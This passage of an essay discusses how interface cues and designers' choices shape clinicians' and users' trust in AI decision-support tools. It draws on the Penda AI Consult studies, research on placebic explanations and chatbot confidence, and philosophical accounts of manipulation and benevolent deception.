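Physicians considered the advice good, but clinicians often did not take it. Neither study showed that patients recovered better, with or without Penda's push for uptake. Whether the campaign was justified depends on how much weight to give physicians' opinion of the advice and how much to give patients' recovery.

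The ratings of the alerts make a strong case for pushing clinicians to follow them. If nine alerts in ten are sound, even an indiscriminate push will improve more decisions than it worsens. Waiting for proof that patients recover faster would mean waiting for a trial with more than 100,000 patients, a standard few primary care routines could meet. In the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, trial co-author Alastair Denniston points out that many primary care patients have conditions that clear up by themselves, so better clinical reasoning may hardly change their outcomes.

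Short-term outcomes can also miss benefits. Njeri was about to treat a four-month-old boy for a cold when a yellow alert told her to check his heart. She heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. If she had sent the boy home, his cold would probably have cleared up within 14 days, and the trial might have counted the visit as a success.

Patients' reports can even make worse care look better. In the first study, 7.9 per cent of patients who received inappropriate medicines sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3 per cent of those who received only appropriate ones. A clinic that judged its clinicians by such figures might reward them for prescribing unnecessary antibiotics.

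But good advice doesn't guarantee a benefit to patients, and acting on it takes time. The trial's best estimate was five fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients. If the AI added 3.4 minutes to each visit, as the first study suggests, avoiding each failure would take about 11 hours of clinicians' time away from other patients. The true figure may be much lower, since the median visit in the trial took 11 minutes in both groups. A campaign that makes clinicians deal with more alerts could raise it.

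The evidence should therefore match what Penda demands of clinicians. Physicians' ratings of the alerts are enough to justify requiring clinicians to read the red ones and teaching them to write their notes in time, but not ranking them by how often they comply. Ranking assumes that the alerts clinicians now reject are as good as the ones they accept. To test that assumption, Penda could run the campaign with a random half of the clinicians who have the tool and have physicians judge the resulting decisions. A claim that the campaign makes patients healthier would need evidence on patients' health.

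A fall in the rate of unresolved alerts cannot justify the campaign, because the rate would fall just as fast if clinicians obeyed a bad model. The target should also be above zero. The panel in the trial rated 4.2 per cent of red alerts unsafe or inappropriate, so a clinician who receives 100 of them should expect about four that she ought not to follow. Yet by the end of the first study, at least a tenth of the clinicians were leaving none unresolved. Penda could keep the measure and make it fairer by having physicians review a sample of each clinician's refusals and credit the justified ones.

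Any evidence for the campaign also applies only to the model that was tested. Penda built AI Consult so that it could easily replace GPT-4o with a cheaper or better model. After a switch, clinicians would probably keep their habit of giving in to red pop-ups, even though the physicians' ratings would not apply to the new model.

### When the model's maker helps write the evidence

OpenAI funded the first study, employed seven of its 18 authors, helped to analyse it and selected the physicians who judged the visits. These ties don't justify dismissing the results, because random assignment and physicians who did not know which group they were rating make the comparison hard to bias, and the paper reports the longer visits, the clinicians' complaints and the lack of a clear benefit to patients.

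A vendor can more easily influence which results come first and what readers conclude from them. OpenAI introduces the study with the claim that "model performance is no longer the limiting factor". If so, the remedy for a disappointing result is to get clinicians to use the model more, which also benefits OpenAI as its seller. The same data also support an explanation less convenient for OpenAI, that some clinicians ignored the alerts because they came late or didn't fit Kenyan practice well, and that the green tick appeared beside many faulty treatment plans.

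The trial was more independent. The Gates Foundation paid for it, and OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no part in the design or analysis. However, two authors held stock options in Penda, so the deployer had an interest in the result. Authors with such an interest can still publish unwelcome findings, as three of Penda's staff, including Korom, did when they co-authored the review that found 7.8 per cent of the first version's responses potentially harmful.

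A deployer that uses a study to persuade its staff should therefore tell them who funded and wrote it. It should also have people with no stake in the product rate the alerts before it starts ranking clinicians on compliance. Penda's managers turned out to be largely right about the red alerts, but when they began the campaign, their only evidence was their own review.

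## Interface cues that raise trust without adding evidence

Penda promoted alerts that its own reviewers had found generally sound. A designer can also raise trust by changing only what surrounds the advice, such as a name, a voice or a few extra sentences. Researchers first tested such changes with a mock-up app and a driving simulator years before chatbots were common, and have since studied the length and wording of chatbots' answers.

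### Explanations with no content

The psychologist Ellen Langer and her colleagues asked 120 people at a library photocopier to let a researcher go first. When the researcher had only a few pages to copy, 60 per cent agreed without being given a reason, and 94 per cent agreed when the researcher claimed to be in a rush. When the researcher gave the empty reason "because I have to make copies", 93 per cent agreed.

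In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019), Eiband, Buschek and colleagues looked for the same effect in a nutrition app. They asked 30 people with a background in IT to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. The app always recommended salad for lunch. Ten people got no explanations, and ten got real ones, which described how the app used the mother's details and how certain its recommendations were. The other ten got empty ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm."

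| Number of people out of ten who | No explanation | Empty explanation | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| Felt they understood how it reached its results | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Chose the salad | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Empty explanations produced nearly as much trust as real ones and at least as strong a feeling of understanding. The researchers had scripted the app's recommendations, so it was equally accurate in every group.

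The explanation for the salad did make a claim about the meal, though. It told people that they would "reach the best result" with the recommended meal because the algorithm had calculated it. That reason is worthless, but people who got no explanations apparently never saw the promise of the best result. The four people in the empty-explanation group who chose the salad all said they wanted the best result for the mother, so they may have been responding to that promise. With only ten people in each group, the difference between none and four choosing the salad could also be due to chance.

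Poor explanations can also lower trust. In *My, my, how can I resist you?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues), people judged whether songs were winners or losers in the Eurovision Song Contest, and fewer followed the AI when it gave plausible but unfaithful explanations than when it gave none. *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them, regardless of the accuracy they had observed. In an experiment with about 200 people, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that neither of two kinds of explanation changed people's confidence in their decisions.

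A designer can't count on an explanation to raise trust, and a rise in trust doesn't show that the explanation was informative. Eiband and colleagues suggest that researchers compare real explanations with empty ones as well as with none. Without the empty explanations, an experiment cannot separate the effect of an explanation's content from the effect of having one at all.

### A self-driving car called Iris

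*The Mind in the Machine* (Waytz, Heafner and Epley, 2014) tested whether human-like features make people trust a self-driving car. The researchers put 100 people in a driving simulator. One group drove a normal car. Another used a car that could control its own steering and speed, while an experimenter read out a script about its features. The last group used the same car, but the researchers called it Iris, referred to it as female and had a recorded human voice deliver almost the same script.

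Participants answered questions about trust after a first drive. On the second drive, another car pulled out and hit them in a crash the researchers had designed to be almost unavoidable. The researchers filmed the participants and recorded their heart rates, treating a calm reaction as a sign of trust. On all the measures combined, people trusted Iris more than the nameless self-driving car by about half a standard deviation. The difference in their reactions to the crash was larger, about two-thirds of a standard deviation. The difference in their answers to the questions alone could have been due to chance.

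Calmness after a crash is an odd measure of trust, since a pleasant voice may relax people whatever they think of the car's driving. The experiment also did not show that people relied on Iris more, for instance by leaving the car in control for longer. People in both self-driving cars looked away from the road just under 3 per cent of the time. But the two cars had the same driving abilities, so any extra trust the name and voice produced did not reflect a difference in safety.

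People in the car named Iris also blamed the car and its makers less for the crash than people in the nameless car did. Blaming them less was reasonable because the other driver had caused the crash. The experiment did not test whether a name and a voice would also reduce blame for a manufacturer whose car was at fault. General Motors paid for part of the research and would have an interest in the answer.

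Waytz and colleagues think that a name and a voice make a machine seem to have a mind, and that people expect something with a mind to be more competent. Human-like cues seem to make chatbots appear to have minds too. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People* (2025) reports that people attribute different mental capacities to a language model presented as a companion. The link between seeming to have a mind and seeming competent is less dependable. *Designing Trustworthy User Interfaces* (Zieglmeier and Lehene, 2021) cites studies in which people found text interfaces more credible than human-like or spoken ones.

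### Longer and more confident chatbot answers

The wording of a chatbot's answer can itself be a trust cue. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked 301 people in the United States to judge how likely a language model's answers were to be correct. For 179 of them, the researchers varied the confidence stated with each answer (sure, somewhat sure or not sure) and the length of the explanation (long, short or none). A typical long explanation had 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and a typical short one had 24 to 34.

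People had more confidence in answers with longer explanations, but the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Given one right and one wrong answer picked at random, they would have been more confident in the right one 54 per cent of the time with long explanations and 57 per cent with none. Guessing would give 50 per cent. On the same measure, the models' internal probabilities, which people never saw, scored 75 to 78 per cent.

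The wording of the model's confidence also strongly affected people, although the researchers had assigned it without regard to how confident the model was. When they looked only at the ratings where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The phrase "I am not sure" was therefore evidence about an answer only when it was chosen to match the model's internal confidence.

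Better judgments about the model did not lead to better answers. On the multiple-choice questions, people chose the model's answer 82 per cent of the time. When they rejected it, they were right 33 per cent of the time, while the model was right on 39 per cent of the same questions. They could recognise a doubtful answer but didn't know enough to improve on it, though outside the experiment they could have looked up the correct one.

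*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) measures how often language models are wrong when their wording is confident. Three models answered 7,494 exam questions in each of five languages, with an expression of confidence in each answer. GPT-4o's near-certain answers were wrong 15 per cent of the time, with rates from 11 per cent in English to 18 per cent in Mandarin. The figure was 39 per cent for the larger of two Llama 3.1 models and 49 per cent for the smaller. The Llama models' confident answers were no more likely to be right than their hesitant ones.

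Consistency can have a similar effect. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People* describes an experiment in which people were more confident in their answers, but no more accurate, when an assistant called Theta was consistent.

Newer models have replaced those that Steyvers, Rathi and their colleagues tested, so the error rates are out of date. People's tendency to take length and certainty as signs of accuracy may have changed less. Some assistants now display their reasoning, which can add far more text than the long explanations did. Designers should test whether that text helps people judge the answer or only makes them more confident in it.

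### From cue to judgment

*Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (Liao and Sundar, 2022) gives a general account of how cues affect trust, based on a long-standing idea in psychology that people judge information in two ways. People sometimes examine information carefully, but when they lack the knowledge, time or motivation to do so, they use a rule of thumb. Someone who sees a certificate may reason that experts have approved the system, and someone who sees an explanation may assume that a system that can explain itself must be competent. In a survey on how people judged websites, the participants, about 2,500 people, mentioned the look of the design more often than any other feature.

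Liao and Sundar don't want designers to eliminate users' rules of thumb, because nobody can examine everything and some rules are usually right. A designer has to know which rule a cue will trigger in which users. Liao and Sundar imagine a symptom checker used by a patient called Eric and a doctor called Jessie. The app lists the symptoms that most influenced its diagnosis. Jessie can use the list as evidence by comparing it with what she knows about the disease, but Eric may only notice that the app has given reasons, and so trust it more and possibly rely on it too much.

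They call a cue *warranted* if it meets three conditions:

1. The designer uses it truthfully.
2. It is relevant to the system's ability, the intentions behind it or the soundness of its process.
3. It leads the intended users to trust the system about as much as it deserves.

The third condition is the hardest to check. The best method is to make the system better or worse and see whether trust rises or falls with it, as in the test by Jacovi and colleagues. When that isn't practical, Liao and Sundar suggest asking whether users are able and motivated to examine the cue carefully and, if they aren't, whether it will trigger a rule of thumb that has little basis.

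The second condition is quite permissive, because a cue can be relevant to one part of the system and raise trust in another. Eric's app lets him withhold personal information, which is a reason to trust its makers with his data. If this setting also makes him more inclined to believe the app's diagnoses, he has drawn a conclusion the setting doesn't support. Liao and Sundar similarly suggest that transparency features may raise trust in a system's purpose or process even when people should not rely on its output.

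### Cues that are expensive to fake

Many trust cues are easy to add, so a dishonest vendor can copy an honest vendor's. Some are standard design advice. Zieglmeier and Lehene recommend certification badges, brand images and messages telling users that the software is encrypting their data. They note that such a message makes users feel more secure without changing what the code does. They tested a design based on this advice with 12 people and report that it can increase trust, but everyone saw the trust-raising version first, so the order may have affected the result.

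Liao and Sundar propose that the industry favour "expensive" cues instead, an idea they take from evolutionary theories of signalling. In those theories, a signal stays reliable if producing it takes more resources than lower-quality individuals have. Liao and Sundar's examples include thorough documentation, audit records and certification by established review boards. They admit that this could put smaller companies at a disadvantage.

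However, they count any investment of money, time or infrastructure as an expense, and a well-funded company with a poor system can make most such investments. A cue separates good systems from bad ones only if it costs more for the bad ones. Suppose two vendors' systems each handle 1,000 cases, and the first is wrong in 1 per cent of them and the second in 5 per cent. A promise to pay $1,000 for every error would cost the first vendor about $10,000 and the second about $50,000. If the promise brought in $30,000 of extra profit before these payouts, only the first vendor would gain. An attractive interactive explanation that cost $20,000 to build and brought in the same $30,000 would pay off for both vendors, so it wouldn't help users tell which system was better.

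By this standard, an internal review board is a weaker cue than Liao and Sundar suggest. In their example, a certificate from the company's own board gives Eric a well-founded reason for trust. But a company with a poor system could set up a lenient board for the same money. An outside auditor who fails bad systems would be much harder to imitate.

### Four common cues

A friendly avatar fails the relevance condition because it gives users no evidence of whether the system is trustworthy. It would look the same if the system started giving dangerous advice. The avatar may still be useful, for example by making an anxious patient more willing to describe her symptoms. Liao and Sundar accept that some irrelevant cues serve other purposes, and suggest making them less prominent while users are deciding how much to trust the system.

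A regulator's clearance badge shows that one version of the system once met a standard. It can be good evidence at first, especially if poor systems often fail the review. But if the system later got worse, the badge would stay the same unless the regulator reviewed the system again and withdrew it. Designers can make the badge more informative by adding the version, the date and the use that the regulator approved, so a doctor can see when the clearance doesn't apply to her patients.

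Citations are different because users can check them. A chatbot that got worse might cite as many sources as before, but the sources might no longer support its claims. Only users who opened them would notice the decline. Designers can help by showing the relevant passage next to each claim, so that checking takes seconds instead of minutes.

A confidence percentage should fall when the system gets worse, but it may not. A diagnostic model may continue to show 95 per cent confidence after the hospital buys a new scanner whose images it often misreads. The percentage will reflect the decline only if somebody regularly checks it against the model's actual accuracy and corrects it.

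Even a genuine confidence score that the model computes for each case can mislead. Suppose an app for diagnosing skin lesions shows 95 per cent confidence in 200 cases and is right in 150 of them, or 75 per cent. A doctor who would be right in 85 per cent of those cases reasonably defers to the app because its score is higher, and she ends up with 150 correct diagnoses instead of 170. The score may still be informative, because the app may be right even less often when it shows 70 per cent. But the score is *uncalibrated*, meaning that the percentages don't match how often the app is right, so the doctor is wrong to compare them with her own record. The hospital could correct this without changing the model, by checking past cases and displaying 75 per cent where the app now displays 95.

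### Whether any interface is neutral

Designers who use tone and polish can reply that they have no neutral alternative, since every interface has some look and every answer has some tone. Even plain wording affects trust. Rathi and colleagues report that people rely less on a model when it hedges, but rely more on plain answers than on ones that express certainty. A designer who deletes "I'm certain" from a chatbot's answers to make them neutral may therefore increase reliance. The effect of a hedge can also depend on the language, since bilingual participants were more likely to disregard expressions of uncertainty in Japanese than in English.

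Polish can also correct unwarranted distrust. If a confusing explanation makes people underestimate a good system, as in the experiment by Nourani and colleagues, a clearer one may only remove suspicion that the designer caused. In *Trust Junk and Evil Knobs*, Wall, Matzen and colleagues define "trust junk" as visual features that raise trust but have no meaningful connection to the model or its data. They cite evidence that people trust beautiful charts more, but allow that trust junk may sometimes help people work with machines, just as decoration can make a chart easier to remember.

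Some cues that raise trust also improve understanding. A readable layout helps people find a warning about a drug's side effects, and a long answer may teach a student some physics even if it doesn't help her judge whether it is right. It would be perverse to make an interface harder to understand because people might trust a clear one.

These are good arguments against banning tone and polish, but they don't justify choosing whichever version raises trust most. A designer can compare versions by measuring how often users accept right advice and how often they accept wrong advice. Suppose that, when users and the AI disagree, users of a plain version accept 60 per cent of the right advice and 30 per cent of the wrong advice, and a warmer version raises these figures to 70 and 45 per cent. If *p* is again the share of disagreements in which the AI is right, the warmer version improves accuracy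 only when 10*p* > 15(1 − *p*), or when *p* is above 0.6. A clearer layout that raised acceptance of right advice to 70 per cent and left acceptance of wrong advice at 30 per cent would improve accuracy whenever *p* is above zero.

The same measurements can show whether users were too suspicious to begin with. In *Healthy skepticism in AI*, Marai, Baaden and colleagues (2026) point out that researchers designed visual explanations to increase trust partly on the assumption that users were reluctant to adopt AI. Their own team recently saw clinicians unconditionally trust a medical model's predictions, including some the team knew were wrong. A more polished interface would probably have made those clinicians' decisions worse.

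## Deceiving users for their own benefit

A designer might add a friendly voice or an empty explanation because she believes users will then make better decisions. This is an example of what Adar, Tan and Teevan (2013), in *Benevolent Deception in Human Computer Interaction*, call *benevolent deception*, which aims to benefit the user as well as the developer. They argue that the stigma attached to deception had led researchers to concentrate on eliminating malicious deception and ignore cases in which deception helps.

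### Deceptions that software users rarely notice

Eytan Adar became interested in systems that deceive users for their own benefit as a student, when he learned how engineers handled faults in early telephone networks. In the 1960s, the switches in the first electronic networks sometimes connected a caller to the wrong number. The engineers could have made the system disconnect or play an error message, but they let the call go through to a stranger. According to Pacific Standard's *How Should We Program Computers to Deceive?*, most callers assumed that they had misdialled, so they hung up and tried again. They went on believing that the network worked without error.

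The callers lost little, and some may have preferred a wrong number to an error message. But the telephone company gained more, because callers blamed themselves for its faults. If the switches had begun to fail more often, callers would have been slow to notice. A diagnostic program would mislead hospital staff in the same way if it reported poor image quality whenever it crashed.

Adar's clearest example of a helpful deception is an arm-wrestling robot for people recovering the use of an arm, many of whom have a fixed idea of how far they can move it. In the version he gives in Vice's *If My Smartphone Was Really That Smart It Would Lie To Me*, a patient who moved his arm 10 degrees yesterday reaches 10 again today, but the robot reports 9. Knowing he can do better, he tries harder and reaches 11. He would probably forgive the false report because it helped him move his arm further, which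 is what he came for.

In other cases, whether deception is acceptable depends on what is at stake. When Netflix's servers failed or were overloaded, the service replaced its personal recommendations with a list of popular films. A viewer who mistook the list for personal recommendations might watch a film they didn't enjoy. But a patient could come to serious harm if a medical program replaced advice based on her records with generic advice without telling her.

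Adar looked for a line between deception that benefits the user and deception that benefits the system's owner at the user's expense. The telephone case shows why that line is hard to draw. Both the callers and the network's owner gained something, and the people who decided that callers were better off not knowing about the mistake worked on the network that caused it.

### Waiting for a search that changes nothing

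People can value a service more when they see it working, even if the work makes no difference to what they get. Buell and Norton (2011), in *The Labor Illusion*, tested this with an imitation travel website that gave everyone the same flights at the same prices. In the first experiment, some of the 266 participants got their results at once and the rest waited 10 to 60 seconds. Some of those who waited saw only a progress bar, while others also saw a changing list of the sites being searched, with fares appearing as the search "found" them. Those who saw the list and fares rated the service's value at 5.36 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.96 for those who saw only the bar.

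Another 118 people each used two rival sites, one instant and one slow, and said which they would choose. When the slow site displayed its search, 62 per cent preferred it after a 30-second wait and 63 per cent after a minute. When it showed only a progress bar, 42 per cent preferred it after 30 seconds and 23 per cent after a minute.

A third experiment counts against the obvious explanation that people thought the slow site had searched more widely. Some participants read a list of about 100 sites that the service was going to search, then waited 30 seconds with only the bar. On average they believed that it had searched 53 sites, while people who watched the search thought it had covered 28. Yet those who watched rated the service higher, at 5.13 against 4.49. They also felt more grateful to the company, and Buell and Norton conclude that a display of effort makes people feel they owe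 something in return. If so, the display worked by making people grateful for effort that nobody had made, rather than by giving them evidence, good or bad, of the service's quality.

It is less clear whether the amount of real work matters. In a fourth experiment, with 116 people, the site claimed to have searched either 3 sites or 36, and the best flight was always the same. Watching the search raised ratings from 4.47 to 5.16 with 36 sites, but only from 4.44 to 4.65 with 3, and the smaller increase could be due to chance. Buell and Norton infer that the quantity of work does not influence the effect, because the two increases did not differ significantly. But an experiment this small could easily have missed a real difference, and if it did, the display would have been partly informative. None of the four experiments measured whether people relied on advice. A medical program that paused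 to list the records it was consulting might gain trust in the same way, but this would need to be tested.

A website can show users a search as it runs without deceiving them, but it deceives them if it holds back finished results or lists sites it isn't searching. Pacific Standard mentions a rumour that Coinstar's coin-counting machines take longer than they need to because customers find a quick count disconcerting. Showing customers the real work can be at least as effective. *Creating Reciprocal Value Through Operational Transparency* describes food-service experiments in which customers could watch the work and staff could see the customers. This raised customer-reported quality by 22.2 per cent and cut service time by 19.2 per cent. Part of that gain came from staff feeling appreciated, so a software company could not expect all of it.

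### A warm voice for a tumour detector

Suppose a hospital has an accurate tumour detector, and its doctors have seen the detector's test results but still follow it too rarely. Each year it marks 100 tumours that the doctors missed at first, and they order a further scan for 40 of them. It also marks 50 harmless spots, and they order a scan for 20 of those. The hospital then gives the detector a warm voice that reads out where each mark is but doesn't mention accuracy. The doctors now order scans for 60 of the tumours and 30 of the harmless spots. Twenty more patients learn in time that they have a tumour, and ten more healthy patients have an unnecessary scan. These numbers are invented, since the experiment with the car called Iris did not show that a voice makes people rely on a machine more.

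The scans are for the patients' good, so the hospital is not treating its doctors paternalistically. A doctor can't make the common complaint that the matter is her own business, as a smoker could to a meddling friend, because the tumours are her patients'. The hospital can already direct her work in ways that nobody may direct her private life, and it could order her to send every marked patient for a scan.

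She has a different complaint about the voice. If the hospital gave her an order, she could ask for the evidence, argue or record an objection. She can do none of that about an influence she hasn't noticed. When a patient asks why he needs another scan, she will say that the mark looked suspicious, unaware that she would have dismissed it if the program had been silent. The hospital has altered her judgment, but she remains responsible for the decision. That wrongs her, though it is a much smaller wrong than leaving a patient with an undetected tumour.

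The patients' interest therefore gives the hospital a strong reason to change what doctors do, but not to do so secretly if an open method would work as well. Pacific Standard describes a case in which no open methods were left. A bus stop outside a care home in Düsseldorf looks real, but no bus ever comes. Residents with dementia who wander off, trying to get home, sit down there and wait until someone gently invites them back inside. This deception is paternalistic but easier to defend than the voice, because the residents may be unable to follow an argument for staying, while the doctors can follow an argument about a tumour detector.

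### Whether the voice manipulates

Philosophers define manipulation in different ways, and whether the voice counts as manipulation depends on the definition. *Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum 2018) defines it as hidden influence, which covertly subverts another person's power to make decisions. An influence is hidden if the person isn't aware of how it works on her and couldn't easily find out by asking herself what had affected her decision. Every doctor hears the voice without being aware of how it affects her judgment. She might find out by muting it for a few months and comparing her decisions, but that isn't easy, so by this definition the hospital is manipulating her.

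Susser and colleagues object to manipulation because it undermines autonomy. *Autonomy and online manipulation* replies that a person can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, so anyone who claims that a technology reduces autonomy needs to test that claim. This seems right about the doctor. She still examines every scan and rejects many marks, and it would take evidence to show that she has lost control of her decisions in general. Her complaint about the hospital's conduct does not depend on her having lost that control.

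The philosopher Michael Klenk argues that manipulation doesn't have to be hidden. *(Online) Manipulation* borrows the example of Janice, who has booked a trip to New York. Her father thinks the city is too dangerous and tells her all weekend that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes. She feels guilty and cancels, though such guilt trips can be obvious. Klenk holds that influence is manipulative when the person exerting it is careless about whether it reveals reasons to the other person. He later dropped the word "carelessness" because it suggested laziness, and a manipulator may plan with great care. *Rethinking Manipulation* restates the test as whether the aim of revealing reasons explains the choice of means. By this test, the hospital manipulated doctors if it tried out ten voices and kept the one they obeyed most, but not if it chose the same voice because they had been mishearing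 the old one.

In *Manipulative Actions* (1996), the philosopher Robert Noggle argues that a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that the manipulator himself thinks they should meet. Iago manipulates Othello by making him jealous while knowing that Othello has no reason to be. The hospital seems to be doing the reverse, since it thinks doctors give the marks too little weight and tries to bring them closer to the right amount. But standards for belief cover a person's reasons as well as how strongly she believes. A doctor who accepts a mark because the voice is warm may be about as confident as she should be, but for a bad reason, and the hospital knows that the reason is bad.

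The legal scholar Cass Sunstein defines manipulation in his 2025 book *Manipulation* as a form of trickery that fails to respect people's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice. The voice bypasses reflection, but a pleasant voice is not obviously a trick, and Sunstein has long held that manipulation comes in degrees. He also objects that manipulators often don't know or don't care what is good for the people they steer. That objection is weak against a hospital that has tested the detector on its own patients, and stronger against a vendor that is paid for each scan.

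The accounts differ most over what would change if the hospital announced why it had added the voice.

| Account | Is the secret voice manipulative? | And after an announcement? |
|---|---|---|
| Susser and colleagues | Yes | No, if doctors can now notice its effect |
| Klenk | Yes, if the hospital chose it to raise compliance | Possibly still yes, if that remains why it uses the voice |
| Noggle | Only if believing for a bad reason counts as a fault | The same, though doctors can now correct for it |
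| Sunstein | Probably, to a mild degree | Probably not, since doctors can reflect on it |

Klenk's test catches overt pressure that a test of secrecy would miss, such as a voice that sounds hurt when a doctor rejects a mark. But it seems too strict when the hospital tells doctors about the voice and lets any of them switch it off. Even if that still counts as manipulation, a doctor who knows what the hospital is doing and can stop it has little to complain about.

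### Reasons to want trust and reasons to give it

The philosopher Pamela Hieronymi argues in *The Reasons of Trust* (2008) that the benefits of trusting someone are not reasons to think that person trustworthy. If a friend accused of theft asks to be believed, believing her would comfort her and might save the friendship, but neither benefit is evidence of whether she took the money. Someone who treats her as innocent only for the sake of the friendship is being kind, but doesn't fully trust her.

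The hospital's reason for adding the voice is a benefit of this sort. Doctors would find more patients' tumours if they trusted the detector, but that can't show a doctor that the shadow in front of her is a tumour. Still, the benefit is more closely connected to the detector's accuracy than in the case of the friend. Following the detector helps patients only because its marks are often right, so a doctor who learns about the benefit also learns something about how accurate it is. She wouldn't learn this from hearing that more trust would shorten her working day or help the hospital recover the cost of the software.

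Hieronymi's argument is about trust, but the hospital only needs reliance, and benefits can be good reasons to act. A driver who is sure that a junction is empty still stops at the red light, because everyone is safer if drivers don't make exceptions. Similarly, a doctor who doubts a particular mark could accept a rule that every marked patient gets a further scan. In the example, the rule would find all 100 tumours, 40 more than the voice does, but also lead to 20 more unnecessary scans. The honest method therefore also works better, unless the scans are dangerous or scarce.

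### What placebos suggest about the defences

The hospital could defend the voice by getting doctors' consent in advance, telling them about the voice, arguing that it corrects a known bias, or pointing to the deaths it prevents. Doctors have long argued over similar defences of placebos, which are treatments with no active ingredient for the patient's condition. A doctor can present a placebo as a real medicine or tell the patient what it is, which makes it an *open-label* placebo. When Jon Tilburt and colleagues surveyed 679 American specialists in internal medicine and rheumatology in 2008, about half said they regularly prescribed placebo treatments. Those who did usually described the treatments to patients as potentially helpful medicines not typically used for their condition.

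Placebos can still work when patients know they are taking them. In 2010, Ted Kaptchuk and colleagues gave 80 patients with irritable bowel syndrome either no pills or pills openly described as inert. After three weeks, 59 per cent of those who took the pills reported adequate relief, compared with 35 per cent of the others. Expectations may have widened the gap, because the researchers had told patients that placebos could produce real improvement, and those without pills knew they were missing out. But a larger trial in 2021 found that open placebos worked about as well as placebos that patients thought might be real medicine.

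A hospital could run the same kind of test by telling doctors why the program had a warm voice. If they still ordered scans for 60 of the 100 tumours, the secrecy was unnecessary. If they went back to 40, the voice had worked only because they didn't understand what it was doing.

Placebos have one advantage over the voice. A patient's trust in a pill can partly justify itself, because she may feel relief if she expects it, whereas a doctor's confidence can't turn a harmless spot into a tumour. But even placebos do this only for some outcomes. In a 2011 trial by Michael Wechsler and colleagues, asthma patients rated their improvement at about 45 per cent after using a placebo inhaler and 50 per cent after a real one. Their measured lung function improved by about 7 per cent with the placebo, no more than with no treatment, and by 20 per cent with the drug. A patient who felt better could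 have been in danger without knowing it. A hospital that judged the voice by doctors' confidence could make the same mistake, so it should count tumours found and needless scans.

Consent in advance can be a reasonable defence of deception, because a person can agree to be deceived without knowing when it will happen. The American Medical Association's ethics code lets a doctor give a placebo without identifying it, provided the patient has agreed to the possibility beforehand. In Vice, Adar makes a similar argument about a phone that overstates travel times to stop its owner being late. He calls this questionable if the company has decided what kind of person she should be, but more acceptable if she has decided that she wants to be punctual. An owner who asks for the false times knows about them, however, so she may allow for them and leave late again.

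Doctors could likewise agree to let the hospital spend a year varying how the program presents its marks, provided it publishes the results. They would not need to know which changes it was making. But an employee can't refuse her employer's plan as easily as a patient can refuse a placebo, so the hospital would have to let doctors refuse without being penalized. It would also need to ask for their consent again when it replaced the program.

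The claim that the voice corrects a bias is weaker. Suppose a patient with a cold wrongly believes she needs antibiotics, and her doctor gives her a sugar pill and calls it medicine. She avoids a useless drug, but she now has more reason to think colds need pills, and she will ask for one next time. The voice would likewise leave doctors' mistaken view of the detector in place. It would also push every doctor to trust the detector more, including those who already follow it too readily and those who, like radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment, count the same evidence twice.

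Preventing serious harm is the best excuse for deceiving somebody, provided that no open method could reasonably prevent it. Placebos rarely meet this standard because they mostly relieve symptoms, and where a disease is dangerous, a deceptive placebo may keep a patient away from treatment that works. The tumour detector could prevent deaths, but the hospital could prevent more with an open rule. The excuse might hold where people have only seconds to act and can't weigh evidence, though designers seldom need to deceive anyone even then. For example, an urgent tone that sounds only when a patient stops breathing gives accurate information.

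### When users find out

All of these defences assume that the voice keeps working, but it may stop if doctors find out that the hospital chose it to steer them. Suppose they learn this after a year. For the next two years they discount everything the program shows them, and order scans for 25 of the 100 tumours it marks each year instead of the original 40. The voice led to 20 extra tumours being found in its first year, but to 30 being missed in the next two. To find more tumours overall, the hospital would have had to keep its secret for more than 18 months. That would be hard, because managers and engineers know about it and some of them will change jobs.

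The distrust could spread to accurate signals because doctors can't tell by looking which parts of the screen the hospital chose for their effect. A calibrated confidence figure might look like another attempt to persuade them. The patient with the arm-wrestling robot would face a similar problem. Once he knew it understated his progress, he would add a degree to whatever it reported. The trick would stop working, and if his arm really had stiffened, he might ignore a reading that should send him back to his physiotherapist. According to Vice, Adar considers honesty generally the best option in technology, partly because of what could happen when such a patient finds out.

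Distrust doesn't always spread this far. Many people know that the button for closing a lift's doors often does nothing, and they still use lifts. But they can see that the lift has reached their floor, whereas a doctor may wait months to learn whether a mark was right. Before adding the voice everywhere, a hospital could test how far doctors' distrust would spread. It could tell a randomly chosen group of doctors what the voice was for and see whether they also began to ignore the confidence figures.

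## Vaccination campaigns and the ethics of promoting trust

Long before hospitals bought tumour detectors, health authorities had to decide how hard to push people towards something that works. During the COVID-19 pandemic, they had trial results showing that vaccines prevented the disease, but many people distrusted the vaccines or the officials who recommended them. Some who refused vaccination died of an illness it would probably have prevented. The Nature editorial *COVID vaccine confidence requires radical transparency* (2020) warned that lost trust is hard to win back and that distrust of one vaccine can spread to others. It added that vaccine hesitancy had already brought measles back to places where it had been largely contained.

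Ethicists have argued for decades about what authorities may do in this position, and researchers have measured how honesty affects both vaccination and trust.

### When health authorities may persuade

In *The Manipulative Nature of Health Communication Research*, Kim Witte wrote that campaigners in her field prefer to talk about health education, but that their ultimate goal is "to manipulate people into practicing healthy behaviors". She wanted researchers to acknowledge this and work out how to use their knowledge ethically.

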